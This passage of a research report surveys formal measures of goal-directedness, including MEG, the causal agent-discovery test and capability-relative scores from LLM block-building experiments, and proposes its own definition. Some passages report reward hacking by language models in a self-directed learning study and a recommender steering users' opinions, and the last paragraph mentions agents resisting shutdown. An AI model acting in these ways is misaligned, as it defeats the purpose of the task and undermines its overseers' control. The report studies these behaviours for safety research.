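In the CoinRun experiment, researchers revealed the agent's goal by moving the coin and watching what the agent did. Several formal measures also rely on a system's behaviour, regardless of its history, and most of them take their idea of a goal from Daniel Dennett.

### Having a goal as being predictable

Dennett distinguished three stances we can take to predict what a system will do. On the physical stance, we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. On the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time even if we don't know what is inside. On the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player who expects a computer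 to protect its queen is using the intentional stance and does not need to know anything about the program.

Dennett claims that all it takes for a system to have a goal is that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Xu and Rivera take this to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Dennett was less of a relativist than that suggests. He held that the patterns in behaviour are objective, even though only someone who adopts the stance can see them.

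Reliable prediction isn't enough, however. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Predictions based on that goal never fail, but we could make them just as well without it. The intentional stance has to be more useful than some alternative, and existing measures differ mainly in which alternative they use.

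### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the intentional stance with a mechanical explanation of the same behaviour. In the paper, a device follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a utility function. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than an enormous list of weights.

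The comparison uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with even odds, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be if a device had produced it, averaged over all the devices under consideration. Call this D, and call the same average for agents A. The probability that the system is an agent is then:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

An explanation that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability thinly, so it gets little credit for fitting the behaviour that occurred.

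Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object that moved along paths they chose, around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, each move could depend only on the object's last move and on what was in the cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. Under the agent explanation, the object headed for one of the balloons but made wrong moves at some rate. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by a factor of about 940, or 9.9 bits. The agent explanation was also favoured, by a factor of nearly 100,000, when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the method can recognise inefficient pursuit of a goal.

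These bits depend on the lists of possible goals and possible devices, and changing either list can reverse which explanation is favoured. For one path that headed for a balloon and then turned towards another, a device was by far the better explanation if agents could have only one goal, but an agent was better if agents could occasionally change goals. The method also has to divide all the probability between its two explanations, even when both are bad. For 100 random moves, it gave 92 per cent to "device", although assigning equal probability to each of the four possible moves would have predicted the path better than either explanation did.

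In theory, the list of devices could include every computer program, with shorter programs counting for more. But some of those programs compute the best way to reach a goal and then follow it, so any agent can pass for a device with only a fixed penalty for the length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

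Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Discovering Agents*. A system that makes a single choice between two options behaves too simply for a goal to shorten the description of its behaviour. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident for an agent, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

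### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare the intentional stance with pure chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

1. Name the system's decisions and the outcomes it might care about, and choose a utility function that scores those outcomes. The mouse decides which way to move, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese.
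2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random policy that achieves it. A less random policy would build in habits that the goal doesn't explain.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that pure chance would get as a predictor.

The score of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the decision that the system then made. In symbols:

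MEG(π, U) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, and the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2. The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is what the system chooses, s is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The original mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policies from step 2 move towards it with a probability q, from 0 to 1, that is the same whichever side the cheese is on. Their average score as predictors is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of −0.50 at q = 0.8. Predicting by chance gives each move a probability of ½ and scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is best predicted by q = 1, which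 scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, but its MEG for cheese is zero because the most random policy with that success rate is to choose a direction by coin toss. A perfect mouse has an MEG of 1 bit with or without the irrelevant lamp, although adding the lamp doubled its functional information from 2 bits to 4.

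For the step-by-step decision problems that MacDermott and colleagues analyse, the best predictor in step 3 is always the policy that does exactly as well as the system itself. For a given utility function, MEG therefore depends only on how well the system does on average. It equals the amount of randomness that any policy must give up to do that well.

This makes MEG more closely related to functional information than it appears. Among mice that toss a coin, about one in 1.8 billion would get the cheese at least 80 times in 100 trials. That fraction corresponds to 30.7 bits, or 0.31 bits per trial. As the number of trials grows, the value per trial approaches 0.28 bits, the mouse's MEG. The reference distribution is random behaviour, so nobody has to decide how common different kinds of mice are.

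MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, doesn't change its MEG score. An older technique from which they developed MEG lacks this property. It would predict a perfect mouse's moves with 88 per cent confidence if cheese were worth +1 and its absence −1, but with 98 per cent confidence if both numbers were doubled, though the preference is the same. They also prove that MEG is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions can't affect, and that its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so ten moves in four directions allow up to 20 bits. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they offer more evidence of a goal, so comparisons between systems make sense only on the same task.

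Because the multiplying number can be negative, a mouse that always flees the cheese gets the same 1 bit as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They also offer a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. The fixed version is better for finding out what a system is steering towards.

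### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know the utility function, we can try every function in a class and keep the highest score. The mouse can only prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. The aimless mouse, which approaches the cheese 30 per cent of the time, had 5.6 bits of functional information when we defined its purpose as approaching at exactly that rate. Its MEG is at most 0.12 bits, because a utility function that scores a single trial can't reward approaching the cheese 30 per cent of the time.

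The same trick works if the outcomes include the system's own actions. Any deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. But if an agent takes instructions, the outcomes have to include the instruction, or an agent that obeys different instructions on different days will look aimless.

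They tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and three times in ten the wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. Each step in the goal earns 10 points, each step on the cliff loses 10, and any other step loses 1. In one experiment, they made the goal longer, and so easier to reach, and measured the best possible policy each time. The scores are in nats:

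| Length of goal | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell as the task got easier, apart from a small rise at the end, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The highest score found stayed about the same. Even with a long goal, the best policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the actual reward did. The first row also shows that the search can miss the highest-scoring utility function. The small neural network used to represent candidate utility functions should have been able to represent the actual reward, which scores 37.8, but the search averaged only 34.3.

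The other experiment replaced some of the agent's best moves with random ones. At 10 per cent random moves, the lowest rate tested, MEG was 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 nats for the best utility function found. Both had fallen close to zero by 70 per cent. A MEG of 2.4 nats is surprisingly low for an agent that nearly always makes the best move. Presumably a few random steps beside a cliff lose so many points that a much more random policy could score equally well on average.

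MacDermott and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop, but warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. It also requires running many policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The measure can also miss a goal if the outcomes chosen for scoring leave it out. When Arghal and colleagues gave their language model two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A MEG score for reaching the square would miss this preference. A low score therefore means a lack of evidence, and the system may still have a goal that nobody thought to name.

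The score also applies only to the conditions in which we observe the system. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ at the first junction and so spend the rest of their time in different places. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" would have predicted the agent about equally well, and only the test levels distinguished the two goals.

### Whether the measurement is objective

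Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures concern MEG. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so every route is optimal, and a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one doing its best to get cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything outside its influence.

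MEG already contains the qualification, because its value is zero when decisions can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but harmless, since they all score zero. A more serious problem is that a hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero. We would have to put cheese in the grid to detect what the mouse is looking for.

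In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the verdict depends on how we model the situation, since the mouse's choices lead it through different states. But if all of these states have the same utility, every policy has the same utility too, and the formula gives zero however we model the situation. If the mouse prefers to fall in sooner, it has a different utility function, and the score for that function may well be positive.

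Their question of whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any cheese is harder to answer. Each added detail, such as wanting the cheese today or wanting only the protein in it, creates a new candidate goal, and no finite set of observations can separate them all. Experimenters can separate any two that matter by building a situation in which they require different moves, as Langosco and colleagues did with colour and shape. If two goals require the same moves in every situation tested, MEG gives both the same score, so the amount of goal-directedness can be clear even when the exact goal is not.

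MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's results must therefore also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This lets testers look for goal-directedness without waiting a week, but they can't use MEG to tell whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

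Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Both mice smell the cheese, and each sees the other's decision while making its own. The causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG's mathematics doesn't allow. Part of this loop is an artefact, because neither mouse can react to a decision before the other has made it. Dividing time into smaller steps removes that part but leaves the strategic part. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other still has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Treating the second mouse's present habits as part of the first one's environment takes less computation and gives a definite score, which holds as long as those habits don't change.

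Rajcic and Søgaard take all this to support their conclusion that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. They add that, on Dennett's view, several interpretations of one system can be equally valid. They are right that the score is undefined until somebody chooses the outcomes and the conditions, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Speed is also undefined until we choose what to measure it against. Two observers who agree on the choices can check each other's figures.

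The comparison with speed is limited, because a simple rule converts a speed relative to the road into a speed relative to a train, but no such rule converts a score for one set of outcomes into a score for another. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to simulate many agents in realistic surroundings and watch for features such as persistence, but someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what the agent is persisting in. Rajcic and Søgaard also grant that the existing measures may be useful tools in suitable settings, so in practice they disagree with MacDermott and colleagues less than their conclusion suggests.

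### Whether the policy would change

MEG has a weakness that neither side of this dispute discusses in detail. It can give a high score to a system whose behaviour fits a goal only by accident, as with the rock in the pipe. If W uses more ink than any other character, the utility function "use as much ink as possible" perfectly predicts the output of the faulty language model that prints only W. The model therefore gets the highest possible score for emptying the cartridge.

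Kenton and colleagues propose a test that excludes both the rock and the faulty model. Under their test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and the faulty model would still print W in a typeface where M used more ink.

They explain the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for heading left. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. If they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse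 usually ends up on the opposite side, it will also start heading left, because that will usually take it to the right.

A further test separates ends from means, which MEG can't do. Suppose the experimenters now deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because where it ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese, while a mouse that simply likes the right-hand square will go on adjusting. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that works out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions. They prove the algorithm correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

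The test can be used to judge a system's influence on people. Suppose a system recommends articles and its readers' opinions become more extreme. Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the system would recommend different articles if people's opinions responded to them differently. If so, it is adapting to its effect on people, and the shift in opinion isn't merely a side effect. Using this test, they find a possible flaw in a design that one of them, Tom Everitt, had judged safe in earlier work with others. The design rewards the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if that model learned from past users, it already reflects how recommendations changed their opinions, and the system can adapt to that.

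Whether a trained network counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most reinforcement learning policies would change only if someone retrained them in the altered environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy. They consider this an insight because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

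Including the training process within the wider boundary makes the verdict depend on history again. A trained network passes on that boundary, but an identical network produced by a random-number generator fails because it had no training process that would have adapted. On the narrower boundary both fail, and so does the maze agent that competently sought the yellow gem. A developer about to release a finished model needs to know what that model will do, and knowing that training would have produced a different one under other conditions doesn't settle that.

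The boundary is less clear for language-model agents, because they can adapt without any change to their weights. When Arghal and colleagues explained in the prompt that a key opens the door blocking the way, the model fetched the key. This information about the consequences of its actions changed the model's policy without retraining, so the model passes a version of the test.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test also depends on an arbitrary label. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it. The algorithm finds an agent if we treat the cheese's position as part of how the world works, which the experimenters can alter, but not if we treat it as one more fact about the situation, even though the mouse is the same. They also object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and Everitt, two of these critics, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

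Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters. One of their examples is a learning system in which an actor chooses moves and a critic predicts rewards. The algorithm correctly finds two agents with different aims in a detailed model of this system, but one agent in a coarser model. The first result partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about multiple agents. However, the algorithm wrongly merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a single goal.

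### Using the abilities a system has

None of these measures distinguishes a mouse with poor eyesight from one that cares only a little about cheese. If both get the cheese eight times in ten, both have a MEG of 0.28 bits. Everitt and colleagues compare a system with what it could have done if it had used its abilities fully:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Goal-directedness (GD) is (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀), where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of random behaviour, and R* is the best average score any policy with the same abilities could get. A system that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, and one that behaves randomly has a GD of 0. The mouse scores 0.8, and random behaviour would score 0.5. If the mouse's eyes are right only 80 per cent of the time, 0.8 is the best it can do, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 1. If it sees perfectly and could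 always reach the cheese, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. GD is a proportion, not a number of bits, and it is undefined for a stone because R* equals R₀.

The difficulty is in finding R*. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts, tested language models on each part separately, and used the results to simulate how well each model would do if it performed equally well on the whole. All the tasks involved three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

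- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, but a model may measure as often as it likes.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, although one action in five is replaced with a random one and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
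- **Combined:** do all of this without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each part, for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres for the three tallest. With errors of about a centimetre, these readings are too close together to rank the blocks reliably. The model wrote that it should probably measure again but didn't, and it built a poor tower.

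A model could score high on goal-directedness without performing well. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how readily each model rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

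The length of the task's text was not the main cause of the models' shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models usually did better than on the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. Its towers got worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter.

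The method assumes that a model uses its ability more fully on a small part of a task than on the whole. A model that fell equally short of its ability on both would appear to have little ability and full goal-directedness, so a score of 1 is weaker evidence than a low score. A low score can also have a benign explanation. Developers often train models to be brief, and a model that stops measuring the blocks early may be reasonably balancing accuracy against speed.

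Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. They also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The shortfalls they found may therefore not apply to current systems. Arghal and colleagues' later results cover a single model and compare it with perfect play rather than with its own abilities. They also report that even leading models did badly in partly visible grids, often revisiting the same places, which makes it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of effort.

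All of these tests give the model its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people with five newer models that had to choose their own goals while learning. People typically explored widely and learned step by step. Some of the models found ways to collect reward that defeated the purpose of the task, and others did poorly throughout despite their general ability. A model's score on assigned goals may therefore be a poor guide to the goals it would choose itself.

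## A combined definition, tested against the other measures

MEG needs somebody to choose the outcomes before it gives a score, and functional information needs somebody to choose the function. If a system's history could make that choice, functional information could supply the amount. The strongest definition that combines the two seems to be this one:

*A system's goal-directedness is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of policies, under a stated reference distribution, that produce the effect for which its policy was selected at least as well as it does.*

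In symbols:

G(π) = −log₂ P(E(π′) ≥ E(π))

Here π is the system's policy, E(π) is how well that policy produces the selected effect, and π′ is a policy drawn at random from the reference distribution. The definition was constructed for this report's tests and doesn't come from any published theory. "Selected" has to include learning from feedback, because otherwise the definition would leave out most trained networks.

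Because the combined definition takes the purpose from the system's history, an observer can't invent one to suit the system. The faulty language model therefore gets no credit for emptying the ink cartridge, and the aimless mouse loses its 5.6 bits. A selected function doesn't come with an amount, so the definition uses rarity to measure one. It can give 2.32 bits to a healthy mouse and zero to a paralysed one, although their legs have the same function.

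Counting policies instead of shapes also keeps the key from getting a high score. Few shapes would open the door, but a key takes no actions, so it has only one possible policy. That makes the fraction 1 and the score zero.

### How the combined definition differs from MEG

Both measures compare a system with a random baseline. The combined definition draws whole policies at random and counts those that do as well as the system. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts each of the system's actions.

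Suppose that a mouse gets the cheese with probability q, and that the reference distribution makes every value of q equally likely. In bits, the two scores are:

G = −log₂(1 − q)

MEG = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The combined definition and MEG can give the same mouse scores that differ in size. The mouse that succeeds eight times in ten scores 2.32 bits on the combined definition and 0.28 bits on MEG. A mouse that tosses a coin scores 1 and 0, and a perfect mouse scores infinity and 1.

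On any one task, however, the two measures put systems in almost the same order. MEG's candidate predictions for a single choice have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · U(d, s))

where U(d, s) is the average utility of choosing d in situation s, and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the prediction concentrates on the best option. The original mouse is best predicted by β = ln 2, or about 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues show that raising β improves the prediction as long as the system's average utility is higher than the predictor's. A system's MEG on a given task therefore rises with its average utility once the system does better than chance, and the combined definition never falls as performance improves. The two disagree only below chance, unless we make MEG negative there.

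The combined definition and MEG can rank two systems in opposite orders when the systems do different tasks. For example, a mouse might see one of eight symbols, four of which mean that the cheese is on the left and four that it is on the right. If it has learned them all and always turns correctly, it follows the only perfect policy of the 2⁸, or 256, deterministic ones, so the combined definition gives it 8 bits. MEG gives it 1 bit, because it makes a single choice between two options. A second mouse runs a maze with three junctions, where a wrong turn leads to a dead end and the cheese is always in the same place. Only one of its eight deterministic policies reaches the cheese, so both measures give it 3 bits. The symbol-reading mouse therefore scores higher than the maze mouse on the combined definition but lower on MEG.

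The combined definition counts all eight responses that the symbol-reader has learned, whereas MEG counts only the one it uses in each run. Neither ranking is obviously right. Learning eight responses seems more like knowledge than pursuit, but memorising three turns isn't a good example of pursuit either. The disagreement disappears if we randomise behaviour instead of policies. On each run, a mouse that tossed a coin at every choice would have a 1 in 2 chance of matching the symbol-reader, which is 1 bit, and a 1 in 8 chance of matching the maze-runner, which is 3 bits. The choice between the two measures is therefore largely a choice of what to randomise.

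### Five accounts and eight cases

The table applies five accounts to the test cases introduced at the start, with the ordinary judgement beside each case. Semantic information has its original meaning here, which concerns survival, and the timescale is short. The causal test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

| Case and ordinary judgement | Functional information, purpose freely chosen | Combined definition | Semantic information | MEG | Causal test |
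|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone: none | Almost any value | Undefined, no selected effect | About zero | Zero | No |
| Key: none | 16.6 bits | Zero | About zero | Zero | No |
| Thermostat: a little | Almost any value | 2 bits | About zero | Up to 1 bit per decision | Only together with its designers |
| Heart: none, but less clearly | High for pumping | Positive | High | Positive, if beats count as decisions | Only together with natural selection |
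| Text predictor: little or none | Up to 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M | Very high | About zero | High for accuracy, zero for events it can't affect | Only together with its training |
| Maze agent that seeks the wrong object: yes | Positive for that object | Depends on how we describe the training | About zero | Positive for that object | Only together with its training |
| Network made by chance: same as its trained twin | Same as its twin | Undefined | About zero, like its twin | Same as its twin | No |
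| Agent with a goal in its prompt: yes | Positive for the named square | Positive only if training selected it for following instructions | About zero | Positive, if the outcomes include the instruction | Yes, if it learns of the change |

The thermostat's 2 bits come from a simple model in which the room is either too cold or warm enough and the heating is either on or off. This model allows four policies, and only one of them keeps the room at the set temperature.

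The combined definition does worst on the text predictor. Training reinforced accurate prediction, so accuracy is the selected effect, and the predictor scores high because hardly any policies predict as well as a trained language model. Requiring a history of selection rules out contrived purposes, but accuracy isn't contrived. MEG can have the same problem, because it treats choosing the right next word just like choosing the side with the cheese. A model that always picked the one right word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score 15.6 bits per word. The MEG score is low only if the analyst leaves accuracy out and considers events that the text might cause. Adding Butlin's requirement that training must have rewarded outputs for their later effects would exclude the text predictor, but it would also exclude a mouse that learned to make a single choice and got its cheese immediately.

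For the maze agent, the combined definition's score depends on how we describe its training. The agent trained on yellow lines and later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Suppose that each test maze offers a single choice between the two, and that all probabilities of choosing the gem are equally likely. If the selected effect was reaching yellow things, 11 per cent of policies do at least as well as the agent, which gives 3.2 bits. If it was reaching lines, 89 per cent do, which gives 0.17 bits. MEG, with the sign added, gives 0.5 bits for yellow things and −0.5 for lines, and an analyst can report both without deciding which one the training selected. The combined definition could also miss a dangerous system, since an agent that skilfully did the opposite of what its training rewarded would score zero.

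Networks made by chance are a problem for the combined definition, as they were for the causal test. A random network that happens to steer the mouse to the cheese every time gets no score, while a trained network with identical behaviour gets 2 bits.

The heart is a weaker objection to the combined definition. Suppose a heart must match one of four rates to each of four levels of demand. It then has 256 deterministic policies and scores 8 bits, more than the thermostat. MEG and semantic information also rank the heart above the thermostat, with MEG giving it up to 2 bits per decision against 1. Since three different measures agree, the ordinary judgement about hearts may be wrong. That judgement may also reflect how much of the regulating is done by nerves outside the heart, in which case the heart alone is the wrong system to score.

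The combined definition clearly agrees with ordinary judgement only on the stone, the key and the thermostat, and on the stone only if we count "undefined" as "none". It also agrees on the prompted agent if the agent's training selected it for following instructions. Unless the definition can be repaired, it agrees on too few cases to serve as a definition of goal-directedness.

### Scoring success under disturbance

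A system that pursues an outcome should still reach it when conditions change, so one fix is to score each policy across many disturbed starting conditions. Suppose the cheese was always on the left during training, and one mouse learned to go towards the cheese while another learned to go left. Under training conditions, these are the only two of the four deterministic policies that always succeed, so each scores 1 bit. If we test them with the cheese on either side, the mouse that follows the cheese scores 2 bits and the mouse that goes left scores 0.42 bits.

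Experimenters already use such tests. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the agent's starting point with the goal, performance didn't change significantly. Adding useless keys had more effect. In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the language model's wrong moves took it towards the key. In the grid with two equally short routes, the model reached its goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with a key and 75.5 per cent without one.

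The drawback is that somebody has to choose the disturbances, and we can't settle that choice by looking at the system's history. If we follow Millikan and use the conditions in which the behaviour was selected, the cheese is always on the left and the two mice get the same score again. Adding disturbances also raises the possible score without any change in the system, just as adding the irrelevant lamp did.

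It also matters whether the system can detect a disturbance. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it can't. A trained maze network can respond when the cheese moves, because its input shows the new position. But if somebody secretly swaps its left and right controls, it will go the wrong way, however much it was organised around cheese. To test that kind of flexibility, we have to let the system learn about the swap and see whether it adjusts, which is the causal test with a graded score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar extension of MEG, calculating the score in deliberately altered environments, but leave it to future work.

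### Comparing systems of equal ability

Another repair is to restrict the reference distribution to policies the system can carry out. This distinguishes the careless mouse from the one with poor eyesight, even though both get the cheese eight times in ten. Suppose each mouse can follow its eyes with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives it eleven possible policies. The careless mouse sees perfectly and follows its eyes 80 per cent of the time. Three of its eleven policies do at least that well, so it scores 1.9 bits. The other mouse's eyes are right only 80 per cent of the time, but it always follows them. None of its other policies does as well, so it scores 3.5 bits.

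The repair should also greatly reduce the text predictor's score, because most of its bits reflect an ability to predict that every policy in the new comparison would have.

But we then have to measure ability separately from performance, as Everitt and colleagues did in their block-building simulations. To find out how high a tower a model could build, they added errors drawn from its separate height estimates to the true heights, then chose the two blocks that would have looked tallest. They repeated this 10,000 times. The method works only for tasks that can be divided into parts like these. A result above 1 would mean that they had misjudged the model's ability. Rajcic and Søgaard, who are sceptical of most such measures, accept that this approach could in theory handle their examples of the stone and the black hole.

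Ability can also be defined too strictly. If it includes everything that affects performance, all the policies in the comparison do equally well and every system scores zero, like a thermostat compared only with identical thermostats. We therefore need to distinguish what a system can't do from what it could do but doesn't. Once we know the best score its abilities allow and the score of random behaviour, we can calculate Everitt and colleagues' proportion directly. It puts the two mice in the same order, at 0.6 and 1. The count of policies adds only how many policies lie between the random and best scores, which depends on the reference distribution.

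### Taking the purpose from present mechanisms

The combined definition fails on the maze agent and the chance network because it takes their purpose from the past. We could instead take the purpose from whatever outcome the system's present mechanisms track and steer towards. The chance network would then have the same purpose as its twin, and the maze agent's purpose would be the one it acts on. Xu and Rivera say that some AI safety researchers already define goal-directed behaviour by its internal structure. One version is based on a "goal-slot", a place in the model that holds whatever it directly optimises for.

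A system may not represent its goal anywhere inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. Some networks, such as the cheese-seeking maze network, do have identifiable activations that guide them. But researchers learn what those activations are for by changing them and watching where the network goes, so the evidence for the purpose is causal and behavioural. MacDermott and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by calculating MEG with utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input.

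A definition can also take the purpose from behaviour alone. Xu and Rivera describe one by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy that is probably the closest existing definition to the combined one. It too compares a policy's utility with that of randomly drawn policies, giving more weight to simple policies. But it searches for the utility function that fits best, with a penalty for complicated ones, so it doesn't need a history. The penalty answers the triviality objection, because a utility function that merely describes everything the system does is as complicated as the system's behaviour. The definition is hard to compute because, as Xu and Rivera point out, it requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program.

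This repair drops the etiological half of the combined definition, whichever method we use. History may still help us choose which purposes to test first, as Brown and Young's predictions from training sequences did, but it no longer determines the answer.

### Whether relativity is a defect

After all these repairs, the score still depends on a purpose and a baseline. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that no measure of agency can avoid this kind of dependence. They take agency to have four parts and argue that judging each one requires a prior choice:

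- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning program might include its random-number generator or only the last layers of its network, and which policy is best can depend on where we draw the line.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But a formal test for this difference, such as Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, depends on which variables are in the model.
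- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A utility function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour at all.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy does different things in different situations, so it adapts in one sense. In another it doesn't, because it always does the same thing in the same situation.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They present a philosophical argument, not a proof. They leave open how to choose a frame but suggest that predictive power might be a good criterion.

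Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so it could no longer be objective. But a system's place in their own three classes depends on how we describe it, so their proposal seems to need a frame too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert tried harder than most to keep the scientist's interests out of their theory, but they still have to choose a timescale. They recommend one on which information affects survival, which for humans could be anything from roughly a tenth of a second to a century.

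Abel and colleagues show that measuring agency requires choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Developers who worry that an agent will resist being switched off have a good reason to choose that outcome, and can do so before they run any tests. The result is just as informative about what the agent will do even though, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert would object, the outcome matters to the developers and not to the agent.

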